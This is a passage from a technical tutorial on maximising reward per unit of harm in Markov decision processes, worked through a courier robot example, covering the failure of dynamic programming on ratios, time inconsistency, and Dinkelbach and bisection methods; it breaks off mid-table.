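Changing the unit of harm doesn't affect how policies rank, because multiplying every harm cost by ten divides every ratio by ten. But changing the zero point for reward can affect the ranking. Suppose the courier also receives a fixed fee of 3 for each job, whether it is fast or careful. The fee doesn't change which policy earns the most reward, with or without a risk budget. But the ratio of careful-careful is now 6/1.5 = 4 and that of fast-careful is only 9/2.5 = 3.6, so to maximise the ratio, the courier should slow down in job A.

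Unavoidable harm has the opposite effect, because a little extra harm changes the ratio less when the robot already does a lot. If each job causes 6 more units of harm instead of paying a fee, fast-fast has the best ratio, at 7.5/10.5 ≈ 0.714, compared with 6/8.5 ≈ 0.706 for fast-careful.

### Origins in operations research and finance

Derman (1962), in *On Sequential Decisions and Markov Chains*, showed for several control problems that the best rules belong to a small subclass, and that linear programming finds them. Zadorojniy and colleagues trace the undiscounted ratio problem to this paper and the discounted version to *Markov Ratio Decision Processes*, by Aggarwal, Chandrasekaran and Nair (1977).

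The discounted version applies the same discount factor to rewards and costs, then divides total discounted reward by total discounted cost. *Ratio rewards in networks* (Aggarwal, Aneja and Nair, 1981) studies the case where every action leads to a known next state, so a policy picks one outgoing link at each node of a network. In the paper's example, with five nodes and a discount factor of 0.8, the best policy earns 1.823 units of reward per unit of cost.

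Finance developed its own ratios, starting at about the same time. Sharpe introduced the best known one in "Mutual Fund Performance" (1966), as his *Online Articles and Papers* page notes. Ma, Liu and Xia (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, list several, which differ mainly in what they divide by:

- The Treynor ratio, from 1965, divides by beta, a measure of the market risk that diversification cannot remove.
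- The Sharpe ratio divides by the standard deviation of the return.
- The Sortino ratio, from 1994, divides by the downside standard deviation, so unusually high returns do not count as risk.
- The Omega ratio, from 2002, divides by the expected amount by which the return falls short of a target.
- The Rachev ratio, from 2004, divides by the conditional value at risk of the return.

Except for beta, these denominators measure the spread or the bad tail of the return. In R/D, the denominator measures harm, which is separate from the return. If a robot earns 5 in every episode and injures someone each time, the standard deviation of its reward is zero, but its D is large.

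The Sharpe ratio also addresses the fixed-fee problem by subtracting the return of a riskless investment before dividing. In an MDP, Ma and colleagues subtract the largest average reward that a policy with zero variance can earn.

### Reward per unit of time, energy or loss

In a process that never ends, we can divide the total reward so far by the total cost so far and take the limit of this ratio as the process continues. *Non-terminating stochastic ratio game* (Aggarwal, Nair and Chandrasekaran, 1980) uses this limit as the payoff in a two-player game. The total cost can be the losses in an indefinite conflict or the time the moves take.

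*Optimal Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Surveillance Tasks* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2024) calls the same quantity efficiency. One example is a cleaning robot that should collect a lot of trash while using little energy. If every step uses one unit of energy, efficiency is the average reward per step, so the average-reward criterion is a ratio with a constant denominator.

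The denominator is not constant when steps take different amounts of time. A semi-Markov process is a Markov process in which the time spent in each state is random. Howard (1964) showed in *Research in Semi-Markovian Decision Structures* that its long-run reward per unit of time is the expected reward per transition divided by the expected time per transition. The distribution of the waiting times affects this rate only through its mean.

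Howard's example is a shop that sells λ items a day on average and orders Q new ones whenever it runs out. An order costs K, and storing one item for a day costs h. One cycle from order to order lasts Q/λ days on average and costs K + hQ(Q + 1)/(2λ). Dividing the cost by the time gives a daily cost of

λK/Q + h(Q + 1)/2,

which is smallest near Q = √(2λK/h). With ten sales a day, K = 20 and h = 0.04, the shop should order 100 items at a time and will pay 4.02 a day. If it minimised the cost per cycle instead, it would order one item at a time and pay 200.04 a day.

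### The average of a ratio is a different objective

R(π)/D(π) is a ratio of expectations. One could also compute reward divided by harm in each episode and average the results. For the courier, the two objectives disagree:

| Policy | Ratio in job A | Ratio in job B | Average of the two | R/D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful-careful | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| fast-careful | 3.33 | 1.00 | 2.17 | 2.40 |
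| careful-fast | 4.00 | 0.83 | 2.42 | 1.29 |
| fast-fast | 3.33 | 0.83 | 2.08 | 1.67 |

The average of the ratios favours careful-careful because it weights every episode equally, regardless of how much reward and harm the episode contains. Over 1,000 episodes, careful-careful earns a reward of about 3,000 with a harm of 1,500, while fast-careful earns about 6,000 with a harm of 2,500. The ratio of expectations is the right one to use if total reward and harm over time are what matter.

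The disagreement fades as runs get longer. If we total the reward and the risk over two episodes before dividing, the expected ratio is already slightly higher for fast-careful (2.28) than for careful-careful (2.25). As the number of episodes grows, fast-careful's ratio of totals converges to 2.4 with probability one.

von Essen and Jobstmann (2011), in *Synthesizing Systems with Optimal Average-Case Behavior for Ratio Objectives*, prove a general version of this. They define the ratio along a single run and add 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which makes no difference once the second total grows without limit. Suppose every policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states. Then almost every run under a fixed stationary policy visits each state with the same long-run frequency, so almost every run has the same ratio, which equals the ratio of the two long-run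 averages.

The condition is necessary. Suppose a single coin toss assigns the courier permanently to job A or job B. A run of fast-careful then has a ratio of either 3.33 or 1, with an average of 2.17, even though R/D is still 2.4.

A policy that keeps changing its behaviour may have no limiting ratio. In an example from the same paper, the process spends 1 step in a state that earns nothing, 2 in a state that earns 1 per step, 4 in the first state again, and so on, with each stay twice as long as the last. With a cost of 1 per step, these step counts make the ratio keep swinging between about ⅓ and ⅔, not between 0 and 1 as stated in the paper. Because the limit may not exist, the formal definition uses the lower limit of the ratio.

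### Three requests, three policies

The courier now has a different best policy for each of the three requests:

| Request | Best policy | Reward | Risk | Chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most reward | fast-fast | 7.5 | 4.5 | nothing |
| Most reward with D ≤ 3 | A fast, B fast a quarter of the time | 6.375 | 3 | the budget |
| Most reward per unit of risk | fast-careful | 6 | 2.5 | nothing |

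Ma and colleagues see the lack of a parameter to choose as an advantage of ratios in general. The usual alternative in finance is to maximise the mean return minus a multiple of its variance, and the choice of that multiple can be subjective.

The ratio still implies a minimum reward per unit of extra risk, but the problem itself determines that minimum. Doing job A fast adds 3 units of reward per unit of extra risk, which raises the average from careful-careful's 2 to 2.4. Doing job B fast as well lowers the average because it adds only 0.75 per unit. Extra risk is worth taking only if it adds more reward per unit than the current average. Algorithms for ratio problems in effect search for this minimum.

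The designer still has to decide how many scratches are as bad as one injury and, as the fixed fee showed, what counts as zero reward.

### An exponent between reward and ratio

Zadorojniy and colleagues generalise the ratio to

R(π)/D(π)^ω, with ω between 0 and 1.

At ω = 0, the denominator is 1 and only reward counts. At ω = 1, the objective is the full ratio. In between, the logarithm of the objective is log R − ω log D, so a 1% increase in risk is worthwhile only if it raises reward by about ω%.

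Here are the values for the courier, leaving out careful-fast, which has less reward and more risk than fast-careful:

| ω | careful-careful | fast-careful | fast-fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 6.00 | **7.50** |
| 0.25 | 2.71 | 4.77 | **5.15** |
| 0.5 | 2.45 | **3.79** | 3.54 |
| 1 | 2.00 | **2.40** | 1.67 |

Going from fast-careful to fast-fast multiplies the risk by 1.8 and the reward by 1.25. The two policies tie when 1.8^ω = 1.25, so the better policy changes at ω = ln 1.25/ln 1.8 ≈ 0.38.

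Limiting ω to at most 1 guarantees that some deterministic policy is optimal, under the positivity and regularity conditions of Zadorojniy and colleagues. Above 1, a randomised policy can be strictly better. With ω = 1.3, for example, the courier should do job B carefully and job A fast two thirds of the time.

### Where the ratio fails as a safety objective

*Reinforcement Learning for Cost-Aware Markov Decision Processes* (Suttle, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lists safe AI as one application of ratio maximisation, along with finance and the design of reward functions. The ratio is appealing because extra harm improves it only when the reward grows more than proportionally. But the ratio ignores scale, so it can favour a policy that achieves very little at almost no risk, or one that does great harm for a large enough reward.

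Suppose the courier can also idle, with a reward of 0.1 and a risk of 0.01 in either job. Idling in both jobs has a ratio of 0.1/0.01 = 10, the best of any policy. This is very safe, but the courier earns only 100 over 1,000 episodes, compared with 6,000 under fast-careful. Chen and colleagues also warn that a system may maximise its efficiency "by doing useless things".

The opposite problem arises if we replace the idle option with a reckless one that has a reward of 5,000 and a risk of 1,000 in either job. Its ratio is 5, so it also beats fast-careful, despite having 400 times the expected harm. An option can do any amount of harm and still have a high ratio if its reward grows in proportion. This seems to me the more serious problem for safety, since an idle robot does no damage.

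The ratio is also sensitive to small errors in D when D is close to zero. If the true risk of idling is 0.05 instead of 0.01, its ratio drops from 10 to 2, and idling in both jobs is no longer the best policy. The same error in the risk of fast-careful would only lower its ratio from 2.4 to 2.36. Maximising the ratio therefore tends to select policies whose small risks have been underestimated, and rare harms are hard to estimate.

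At D = 0 the ratio has no finite value. Derman rules this case out by assuming that the denominator is always positive, as do Aggarwal and colleagues. Von Essen and Jobstmann allow it, and under their definition a run with positive long-run reward and no cost has an infinite ratio. All harmless policies with positive long-run reward would then tie, whether that reward is 0.1 or 100.

If R is negative, increasing the risk while R stays the same raises the ratio. For example, if two policies both lose 2 per episode and have risks of 1 and 4, their ratios are −2 and −0.5, so maximising the ratio picks the riskier one. Zadorojniy and colleagues rule this out by assuming that reward and risk are positive for every policy.

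Their experiment uses a different sign convention. A simulated agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid, with a reward of −5 for most cells and a risk score of −1 for high risk, −5 for medium and −10 for low. Since both totals are negative, they minimise the ratio, that is, the travel penalty per unit of safety. They found that when the high and low scores are close together, tiny changes in reward can move the best route to the dangerous edge of the grid, "effectively ignoring risk". The agent spends most of its time near the goal, so a few steps along a distant edge hardly affect the total. As with the courier's unavoidable harm, a large constant part in the denominator means that the part the agent controls has little effect on the ratio.

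### Repairs and what they cost

A **reward floor** limits idling. With the idle option available and a floor of R ≥ 6, the courier's best policy is fast-careful again. With a floor of 5.5, the courier should do job A fast, do job B carefully 47% of the time, and otherwise idle on job B. However, someone has to choose the floor, and the best policy may have to randomize between actions.

When a reward floor excludes the policy with the best ratio, the problem becomes a constrained MDP that minimises risk for a required reward. Gradually blending any policy above the floor with the excluded one never lowers the ratio, so some best remaining policy earns exactly the floor. Among policies with the same reward, the one with the least risk has the best ratio.

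A **risk budget** rules out the reckless option. By the same argument, if the budget excludes the policy with the best ratio, the problem becomes maximising reward within that budget. With b = 2 and only the original actions, the courier should do job B carefully and job A fast half of the time, for a ratio of 4.5/2 = 2.25. A budget does not rule out idling, which fits almost any budget.

A **smaller ω** gives more weight to the size of the reward. With the idle option available, the courier idles in both jobs if ω is above about 0.78, does job A fast and idles in job B if ω is between 0.36 and 0.78, and does both jobs fast if ω is below 0.36. An exponent of 0.5 therefore makes the courier do job A, the one worth doing, instead of idling in both. But there is no obvious way to choose ω, and lowering it makes the reckless option even more attractive.

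A fourth repair, from Chen and colleagues, is to **require a task**. Their agent must, with probability one, keep returning to certain target states forever, and it maximises efficiency subject to that constraint. Their method finds the most efficient policy, then mixes in, with a small probability at each step, a policy that reaches every state.

The result is only nearly optimal, which is unavoidable in general. The task sets no minimum frequency, so an agent can always gain a little efficiency by visiting the targets less often. A finite-memory policy may never reach the best value, and an infinite-memory policy that reaches it visits the targets less and less often. If the robot is there to do the task, requiring a minimum frequency is safer, and this is a linear constraint on the occupancy measure.

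### When to use a ratio and when to use a budget

The choice depends on whether the agent can repeat its activity as often as it likes. Suppose the courier may cause a total expected harm of 3,000 over its lifetime, and can take as many jobs as it wants until then. A policy with risk D lasts for 3,000/D episodes and earns R in each, so its total reward is 3,000 × R/D:

| Policy | Episodes | Total reward |
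|---|---|---|
| careful-careful | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| fast-careful | 1,200 | 7,200 |
| fast-fast | 667 | 5,000 |
| idle in both jobs | 300,000 | 30,000 |

Here the ratio gives the right ranking, even for idling. If episodes are unlimited and only total harm is capped, 300,000 nearly harmless episodes are the best use of the harm allowance. Idling looked absurd earlier because a robot's time is also limited.

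Now suppose the courier has 1,000 episodes and the same total allowance. It can cause an average of 3 units of harm per episode, which is the budget problem with b = 3. The randomised policy from that problem earns 6,375, fast-careful earns 6,000 and leaves 500 units of the allowance unused, and idling earns 100.

A ratio is therefore a natural goal when the denominator is the scarce resource and the agent can scale its activity freely. Examples of such resources are time in Howard's inventory problem and energy in a robot's battery. Ratios are popular in finance for the same reason, since an investor can first pick the portfolio with the best ratio and then adjust the total risk by holding cash or borrowing. A budget is better when the amount of work is fixed or when no reward can justify harm above a certain level.

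## Why dynamic programming fails on a ratio

Suppose the coin flip gives the courier job A. Doing the job carefully has a ratio of 4/1 = 4, and doing it fast has a ratio of 10/3 ≈ 3.33, so careful looks better. In job B, careful also has the better ratio, 1.00 against 0.83. But picking the better ratio in each job gives the careful-careful policy, which has an overall ratio of 2.00. The best policy is fast-careful, at 2.40.

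Suppose doing job B carefully now earns 8 with a risk of 1, while the rest of the courier's table, including every row for job A, stays the same.

| Policy | R/D, original job B | R/D, changed job B |
|---|---|---|
| careful-careful | 2.00 | **6.00** |
| fast-careful | **2.40** | 4.50 |
| careful-fast | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| fast-fast | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The best action in job A changes from fast to careful, even though job A never leads to job B. The Bellman equation computes the value of a state from its own rewards and the states that follow it, and for job A these are the same in both versions. So a value computed from job A alone can't determine the best action there.

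Doing A fast earns 3 per unit of extra risk, so it raises the overall ratio exactly when the ratio with a careful A is below 3. If the robot earns r in job B at a risk of d, the condition is (4 + r)/(1 + d) < 3, or r < 3d − 1. The original job B (r = 2, d = 2) satisfies this condition, but the changed one (r = 8, d = 1) does not.

The best action in A also depends on how often each job comes up. With the original numbers, fast is better as long as job A comes up in less than 80% of episodes. At 90%, careful-careful has a ratio of 3.45, compared with 3.17 for fast-careful. Plain discounted reward, unlike the ratio, has one policy that is best from every starting state. White (1988) calls this property "uniformity" in *Mean, Variance, and Probabilistic Criteria in Finite Markov Decision Processes*.

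### A ratio of sums is not a sum of ratios

The overall ratio is the average of the two jobs' ratios, weighted by each job's share of the total risk. Under careful-careful, job A accounts for a third of the risk, so the overall ratio is ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2. Under fast-careful, it accounts for 60%, so the overall ratio is 0.6 × 3.33 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.4. Doing A fast lowers A's ratio, but it also shifts weight to A, whose ratio is still much higher than B's. With the changed job B, which has a ratio of 8, the same shift moves weight away from the job with the higher ratio, and the overall ratio falls.

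For plain reward, the weights are the probabilities of the two jobs, which the robot can't influence. It can therefore improve each job separately.

The same problem appears in a recursion over steps. Suppose a step earns 6 at a risk of 1, and the rest of the run has a ratio of 2. If the rest earns 2 at a risk of 1, the whole run has a ratio of 8/2 = 4. If it earns 20 at a risk of 10, the whole run has a ratio of 26/11 ≈ 2.36. The next state's ratio is therefore not enough to compute the current state's ratio, even when the policy is fixed.

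Passing back both totals instead of their ratio lets us evaluate a given policy, because expected reward and expected risk each have their own recursion. But to choose an action we have to compare pairs of totals, and for job A neither (4, 1) nor (10, 3) is better on both counts. We could keep both pairs and postpone the choice, but the list of pairs can double with every step. For example, suppose there are 20 jobs in a row, and speeding up the first adds 1 to both reward and risk, the second adds 2, the third adds 4, and so on. Then there are more than a million possible pairs, and none is better than another on both counts.

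### An agent that re-plans changes its mind

Before the coin flip, the courier's best plan is to do job A fast. Once the coin comes up A, job B can't happen in this episode, and doing job A carefully gives the better ratio for that job alone. So the rest of an optimal plan is not optimal for the remaining problem, which violates Bellman's principle of optimality. A courier that re-plans after every flip and considers only the current episode chooses careful for both jobs and gets a ratio of 2.00.

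This is usually called time inconsistency. *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (2023) points out that when Bellman's principle holds, a policy that is optimal from the starting point stays optimal along the way. When the principle fails, one option is to find the best policy from a fixed starting point and keep to it. Maximising R(π)/D(π) amounts to doing this.

Risk budgets have the same problem. In *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) analyse an example by Haviv (1996), in which an agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states on average. A coin flip sends the agent either to a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states, or to a state where it chooses between two actions. The first action leads to a region where it earns 10 per step, and the second to a region where it earns 20 per step but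 spends 10% of its time in bad states. If the agent starts before the coin flip, the second action breaks the budget, because the average of 20% and 10% is 15%. If it starts at the choice, the second action fits the budget and earns it twice as much as the first.

Chong and colleagues show that the original plan is still optimal at the later state if the budget is adjusted for the other branch. In Haviv's example, this reduces the budget at the choice from 12.5% to 5%. We can correct a ratio in a similar way by adding the other branch's reward and risk. In job A, the courier should maximise (r + 2)/(d + 2), where the 2s are the reward and risk of doing job B carefully. This gives 6/3 = 2 for careful and 12/5 = 2.4 for fast, so the courier correctly chooses fast. However, the courier needs to know the best policy for job B before it can choose in job A, and in a larger problem it would need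 to know the best policy for every other branch.

It is debatable whether the agent should stick to its plan. Chong and colleagues quote Shapiro's requirement that optimal decisions should not depend on scenarios we already know cannot happen. By this standard, a courier that has drawn job A should ignore job B. This is a strong objection to the plan if there is only one episode, but over many episodes, doing A fast gives the better ratio of total reward to total harm.

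Such plans can be strange under a budget. In an example from the same paper, a person with a small chance of winning the lottery must be broke at most 30% of the time on average. If the chance of winning is below 1/11, the best policy is to squander the winnings, because such a rare case hardly affects the average. The ratio doesn't have this particular flaw. A rare branch adds little reward but also little risk, so extra risk there raises the ratio only if it earns more reward per unit than the overall ratio. Doing job B fast adds only 0.75 of reward per unit of risk, so it lowers the courier's ratio however rarely the job comes up.

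Another response is to look for an equilibrium, a plan that the agent has no reason to abandon later. *Here, there and everywhere* (2026) studies problems whose objective changes with the current state. It proves an extended version of the dynamic programming principle for equilibria, with extra terms for the change in value due only to the changing objective. If the courier judges each job by that job's own ratio, the equilibrium is careful-careful. That plan is consistent, but its ratio is one sixth below the best achievable.

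Time inconsistency can disappear when the process never ends. *Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Linear Temporal Logic* (2024) proves that the long-run ratio along a run depends only on the states and actions that occur infinitely often, so any finite beginning is irrelevant. If the courier flips its coin again after every job forever, it faces the same problem at each point, and re-planning always leads back to fast-careful. But the right action in A still depends on the numbers in B, so a Bellman equation for the ratio fails even when re-planning never changes the plan.

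### Running totals do not repair the recursion

Adding the harm so far to the state was enough for budgets on the harm in a single run, but adding the reward and the risk so far isn't enough for the ratio. In the courier's one-job episodes, both totals are zero when the coin lands, so adding them gives the robot no new information. The robot needs information about the other branch, which its own past doesn't contain.

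Longer runs show the difference more clearly. Let each run consist of two jobs, each assigned by its own coin flip, and compare four ways of planning:

| Planning method | R | D | R/D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best plan made at the start | 12 | 5 | 2.40 |
| Re-plan at each job, including the totals so far | 10.5 | 4.5 | 2.33 |
| Re-plan at each job, ignoring the past | 9 | 4 | 2.25 |
| Dynamic programming on each run's final ratio | 7.5 | 3.5 | 2.14 |

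A re-planning courier does better when it uses the totals, but it still falls short of 2.40. Suppose it draws job A, does it fast, and then draws job A again. Its totals are 10 and 3, so doing the second job carefully gives 14/4 = 3.5, and doing it fast gives 20/6 ≈ 3.33. It chooses careful, although the best plan is to choose fast. Its calculation includes this run's whole history but leaves out the runs that include job B.

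Dynamic programming is valid in the last row because the state includes the totals and the courier receives their ratio as a single reward at the end of the run. However, this maximises the average of the runs' ratios, not R/D. The resulting policy has the highest average of any policy, 2.35 compared with 2.28 for the plan in the first row, but the lowest R/D of the four in the table.

Memory can't raise the best ratio in any other problem either, because a policy's occupancy measure determines both its R/D and whether it meets a budget on expected harm.

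The courier does need one number from outside job A, the best overall ratio, because the policy that achieves it also maximises reward minus that ratio times risk. *Optimal Nudging* (2015) restates this classical result for decision processes.

### Risk measures that break the recursion on their own

Ma and colleagues distinguish two obstacles to optimising the Sharpe ratio by dynamic programming. The first is that the objective is a fraction, and the second is that the recursion fails for risk measures such as variance even without a fraction.

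The courier example shows this too. Suppose we want its reward to vary as little as possible from episode to episode. The best policy is then careful-fast, with rewards of 4 and 5 and a variance of 0.25. If a careful job A paid 3 instead of 4, the best policy would be careful-careful, with rewards of 3 and 2. The best action in B changes because a reward in A changed, even though the objective is not a ratio. The cause is the squared mean in the variance, E[W²] − (E[W])², where W is the reward of an episode. Squaring the mean multiplies rewards from different branches together.

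The fraction and the risk measure are independent obstacles to dynamic programming. R − λD has neither, so dynamic programming works. R/D has only the fraction. In mean reward minus a multiple of the reward's variance, the only obstacle is the risk measure, and one repair is to replace the mean inside the variance with a fixed number. The Sharpe ratio has both obstacles.

For some risk measures, dynamic programming works if the state includes more information. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) considers the expected value of the largest single cost in a run. Suppose the current step costs 4 and the largest later cost will be 0 or 6 with equal probability. The expected maximum is ½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 5. Taking the larger of the current cost, 4, and the expected later maximum, 3, gives 4 instead. Including the largest cost so far in the state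 fixes this error.

Ma and colleagues write that dynamic programming is invalid for "most, if not all, risk measures". There is at least one important exception, the entropic risk measure, which Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe as the most widely used one in risk-sensitive dynamic decisions. In terms of reward, it ranks policies by

−(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θW)],

where a larger θ > 0 means more aversion to risk. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so for undiscounted totals each step just multiplies the expected exponential of the rest by a factor. That expectation can serve as the value of a state.

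Variance can also make the problem itself hard. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that maximising expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, with a limit on the variance of that total, is NP-hard in some cases. In others it is strongly NP-hard, meaning that it remains hard even when all the numbers in the problem are small.

### The ratio has no false peaks

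With expected harm as the denominator, the ratio is much easier to optimise than the failure of the Bellman equation might suggest. R and D are both linear in the occupancy measure. If we move along a straight line from one measure to another, with t running from 0 to 1, the ratio has the form

(a + bt)/(c + et),

and its derivative is (bc − ae)/(c + et)². As long as the risk is positive, the sign of the derivative is the same for every t. So the ratio rises along the whole line, falls along the whole line, or stays constant. A function with this property is called quasi-linear.

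For example, the line from careful-careful to fast-careful has the ratio (3 + 3t)/(1.5 + t), which rises steadily from 2.00 to 2.40.

This rules out false local optima, because from any measure that isn't the best, the ratio rises as soon as we move straight towards a better one. It also explains why a deterministic policy is enough. The ratio can't have its only maximum strictly between two other points, so it reaches its maximum at one of the polytope's corners. Luo and Pappas show that for other nonlinear functions of K totals, the optimum may require a mixture of up to K deterministic policies.

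Changing one action at a time can even improve a policy, if each change is judged by the overall ratio. Starting from fast-fast at 1.67, the courier can switch job B to careful and reach 2.40. Starting from careful-careful at 2.00, it can switch job A to fast and also reach 2.40. The switch in job A looks bad only if the courier compares the ratios within that job, which fall from 4 to 3.33.

False peaks can occur, however, in the family R/D^ω for ω strictly between 0 and 1. Zadorojniy and colleagues prove that this objective has no peak in the interior of an edge, but it can dip between two corners. With ω = 0.4, fast-careful scores 4.16, fast-fast scores 4.11, and the occupancy measure halfway between them scores 4.09. Fast-fast is therefore a local peak but not the best policy, and a search that only accepts improvements could get stuck there.

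Some ratios with a nonlinear denominator still have no local optima other than global ones. In *Occupancy Information Ratio*, Suttle, Koppel and Liu (2022) minimise the ratio of average cost to the sum of a constant and the entropy of the visited states, which measures how evenly the agent explores. This objective is not convex in the occupancy measure, but it is quasiconvex, meaning that the measures with a ratio below any given level form a convex set. They use this to show that, under suitable conditions, every point where the policy gradient is zero is a global optimum. This matters for learning because gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters, not its occupancy measure.

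Zadorojniy and colleagues note that computing the best R/D reduces to a linear program and so can be done in polynomial time. It is therefore not hard in the sense that problems with variance constraints are. They describe as open whether a strongly polynomial algorithm exists, meaning one whose number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of states and actions and not on the size of the rewards, risks and probabilities. Ye had already shown in 2011 that a version of the simplex method is strongly polynomial for ordinary discounted MDPs with a fixed discount factor.

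## Turning the ratio into a sequence of ordinary problems

The policy with the best ratio also maximises R − κ\*D, where κ\* is the best ratio. If we knew κ\*, we could subtract κ\* times the harm cost from each reward and solve an ordinary MDP. We don't know it in advance, but we can start from a guess and correct it.

### Dinkelbach iteration

The standard way to correct the guess has three steps:

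1. Pick a starting value for κ, such as 0.
2. Solve the ordinary MDP in which each action has reward r(s, a) − κd(s, a).
3. If the best value of R − κD is zero, stop. Otherwise, set κ to the ratio R/D of the policy just found and return to step 2.

In step 2, κ is a constant, so the Bellman equation applies with r(s, a) − κd(s, a) as the reward. For discounted problems, the best value of R − κD is the average of V(s) over the starting states. Step 3 requires R and D separately, and each can be computed with its own recursion once the policy is fixed.

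Chen, Zheng and Xia (2025), in *Accelerated Dinkelbach Method*, credit Isbell and Marlow with first using this method for ratios of linear functions, and Dinkelbach (1967) with extending it to nonlinear ones.

For the courier, starting from κ = 0, the iteration runs as follows. The middle columns give r − κd for each action.

| κ | A careful | A fast | B careful | B fast | Best policy | Best R − κD | Its ratio |
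|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 5 | fast-fast | 7.5 | 1.67 |
| 1.67 | 2.33 | 5 | −1.33 | −5 | fast-careful | 1.83 | 2.40 |
| 2.40 | 1.6 | 2.8 | −2.8 | −9.4 | fast-careful | 0 | 2.40 |

In the last row, the gain of 2.8 in job A cancels the loss of 2.8 in job B, so the iteration stops. Each row compares the actions one job at a time, as dynamic programming does. Fast is the better choice in job A in every row, although careful has the better ratio within that job.

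Von Essen and Jobstmann use Isbell and Marlow's version, solving each ordinary problem as a linear program. In their test, a server handles requests from two clients and should minimise the number of requests per acknowledgement that answers a pending request. Their program built and solved the MDP, which has 24 states and 288 edges, in under 100 milliseconds on a laptop. The resulting server answers about 10 out of every 12 requests.

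### Why each step improves the ratio

Let F(κ) be the best value of R − κD over all policies, and assume that every policy has positive risk. Suppose κ is the ratio of some policy. That policy has R − κD = 0, so F(κ) is at least zero. There are two cases:

- If F(κ) > 0, the policy found in step 2 has R > κD. Dividing by D shows that its ratio is higher than κ.
- If F(κ) = 0, every policy has R ≤ κD, so no policy has a ratio above κ.

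The starting κ does not have to be the ratio of a policy. Ma and colleagues point out that if it is too high, the next κ is at most κ\*, because it is the ratio of an actual policy. In the courier example, starting from κ = 5 makes careful-careful the best policy, with R − κD = −4.5 and a ratio of 2. At κ = 2, the best policy is fast-careful, and the next round confirms it.

The proof requires the true maximum in step 2. Suppose a faulty solver returns careful-careful again at κ = 2. Its value is zero, so the iteration stops at a ratio of 2.00, even though fast-careful has a value of 1. *Energy Efficiency in Secure Multi-Antenna Systems* (2015) warns that this requirement applies to ratios in general, and that finding the global maximum at each step can be NP-hard. Dynamic programming finds the maximum easily when the denominator is expected harm, but a variance in the denominator makes this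 step harder.

### How many steps it takes

For a fixed policy, R − κD is a straight line in κ with slope −D that reaches zero at the policy's ratio. At each κ, F equals the highest of these lines. For the courier, F(κ) is 7.5 − 4.5κ up to κ = 0.75, then 6 − 2.5κ up to κ = 3, and 3 − 1.5κ after that. Dinkelbach iteration is Newton's method for finding the zero of F, since it follows the current line to zero and then switches to whichever line is highest there.

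Each round has an optimal deterministic policy, and the ratio rises until the iteration stops. There are finitely many such policies, so the iteration must end. *A simulation-optimization approach for fractional, profitability-oriented inventory control under service-level type constraints* (2026) proves that it takes at most as many steps as there are different ratios. This bound is four for the courier but can be more than a million with twenty states and two actions in each, so we need a better one.

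We can get one by comparing consecutive rounds. Let F₁ and D₁ be the best value and the risk of the policy found in one round, and F₂ and D₂ those in the next. Between the rounds, κ rises by F₁/D₁. The second policy was already available in the first round, where its value was F₂ + D₂F₁/D₁. This can't exceed F₁, so

F₂/F₁ + D₂/D₁ ≤ 1.

*An Accelerated Newton–Dinkelbach Method* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2020) describes this inequality as well known. It implies that each round reduces the product of F and D to at most a quarter of its previous value. For example, if F starts at 1,000 and the risks of all policies are within a factor of 100 of each other, F is below 0.001 after at most 14 further rounds. For the courier, the product falls from 33.75 to 4.58 and then to zero.

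Ma and colleagues prove that the convergence is superlinear, which means that the error shrinks by a larger and larger factor. Let D\* be the risk of the best policy and Dₜ that of the policy found in round t. Since the round-t policy is at least as good as the best-ratio policy at the current κ,

κ\* − κₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − D\*/Dₜ)(κ\* − κₜ).

In the courier's first round, the bound on the factor is 1 − 2.5/4.5 ≈ 0.44, and the error falls from 2.4 to 0.73, a factor of 0.31. As the policies approach the best one, Dₜ approaches D\* and the factor goes to zero. The theorem has four conditions:

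- The set of policies is compact.
- R and D are continuous.
- D is at least some positive constant for every policy.
- Only one policy is optimal.

According to Chen, Zheng and Xia, convergence is quadratic if F is twice continuously differentiable, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step near the end. In a finite MDP, F has kinks where the best policy changes, so that theorem doesn't apply. But the iteration then reaches the exact solution in finitely many steps, even if several policies tie.

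We can also stop early and still bound the error in κ. The best-ratio policy has R − κD = (κ\* − κ)D\*, which is at most F(κ), so the error is at most F(κ) divided by the smallest risk of any policy. After the courier's first round, this bound is 1.83/1.5 ≈ 1.22, while the true error is 0.73. When the smallest risk is close to zero, a small F(κ) does not guarantee a small error.

None of this gives a strongly polynomial algorithm, because the bound of 14 rounds depends on the sizes of the numbers. Dadush and colleagues have a strongly polynomial bound for a related class of problems. They try a step in κ twice as long as Newton's method would take, and keep it if it doesn't overshoot. With m unknowns that are each 0 or 1, this takes on the order of m log m steps. The courier's deterministic policies have occupancy entries of 0 or ½, so the bound applies after doubling them. In most MDPs,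 however, these entries can take many different fractional values.

One other special case is solved, in which every action leads to a known next state. A deterministic policy then ends up repeating a cycle, and its long-run ratio is the cycle's total reward divided by its total risk. Dadush and colleagues credit Megiddo with the first strongly polynomial algorithm for the equivalent problem of finding the cycle with the lowest cost per unit of time.

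### Bisection and two-sided bounds

F(κ) is positive when κ is below κ\* and negative when κ is above it, so we can also search for κ\* by bisection. We start with an interval that contains κ\*, solve the ordinary MDP at its midpoint, and keep the upper half if F is positive there or the lower half if F is negative. For the courier, we can start with the interval from 0 to 4, because no single job has a ratio above 4.

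| Midpoint κ | Best policy | F(κ) | New interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | fast-careful | 1 | 2 to 4 |
| 3 | careful-careful and fast-careful tie | −1.5 | 2 to 3 |
| 2.5 | fast-careful | −0.25 | 2 to 2.5 |
| 2.25 | fast-careful | 0.375 | 2.25 to 2.5 |

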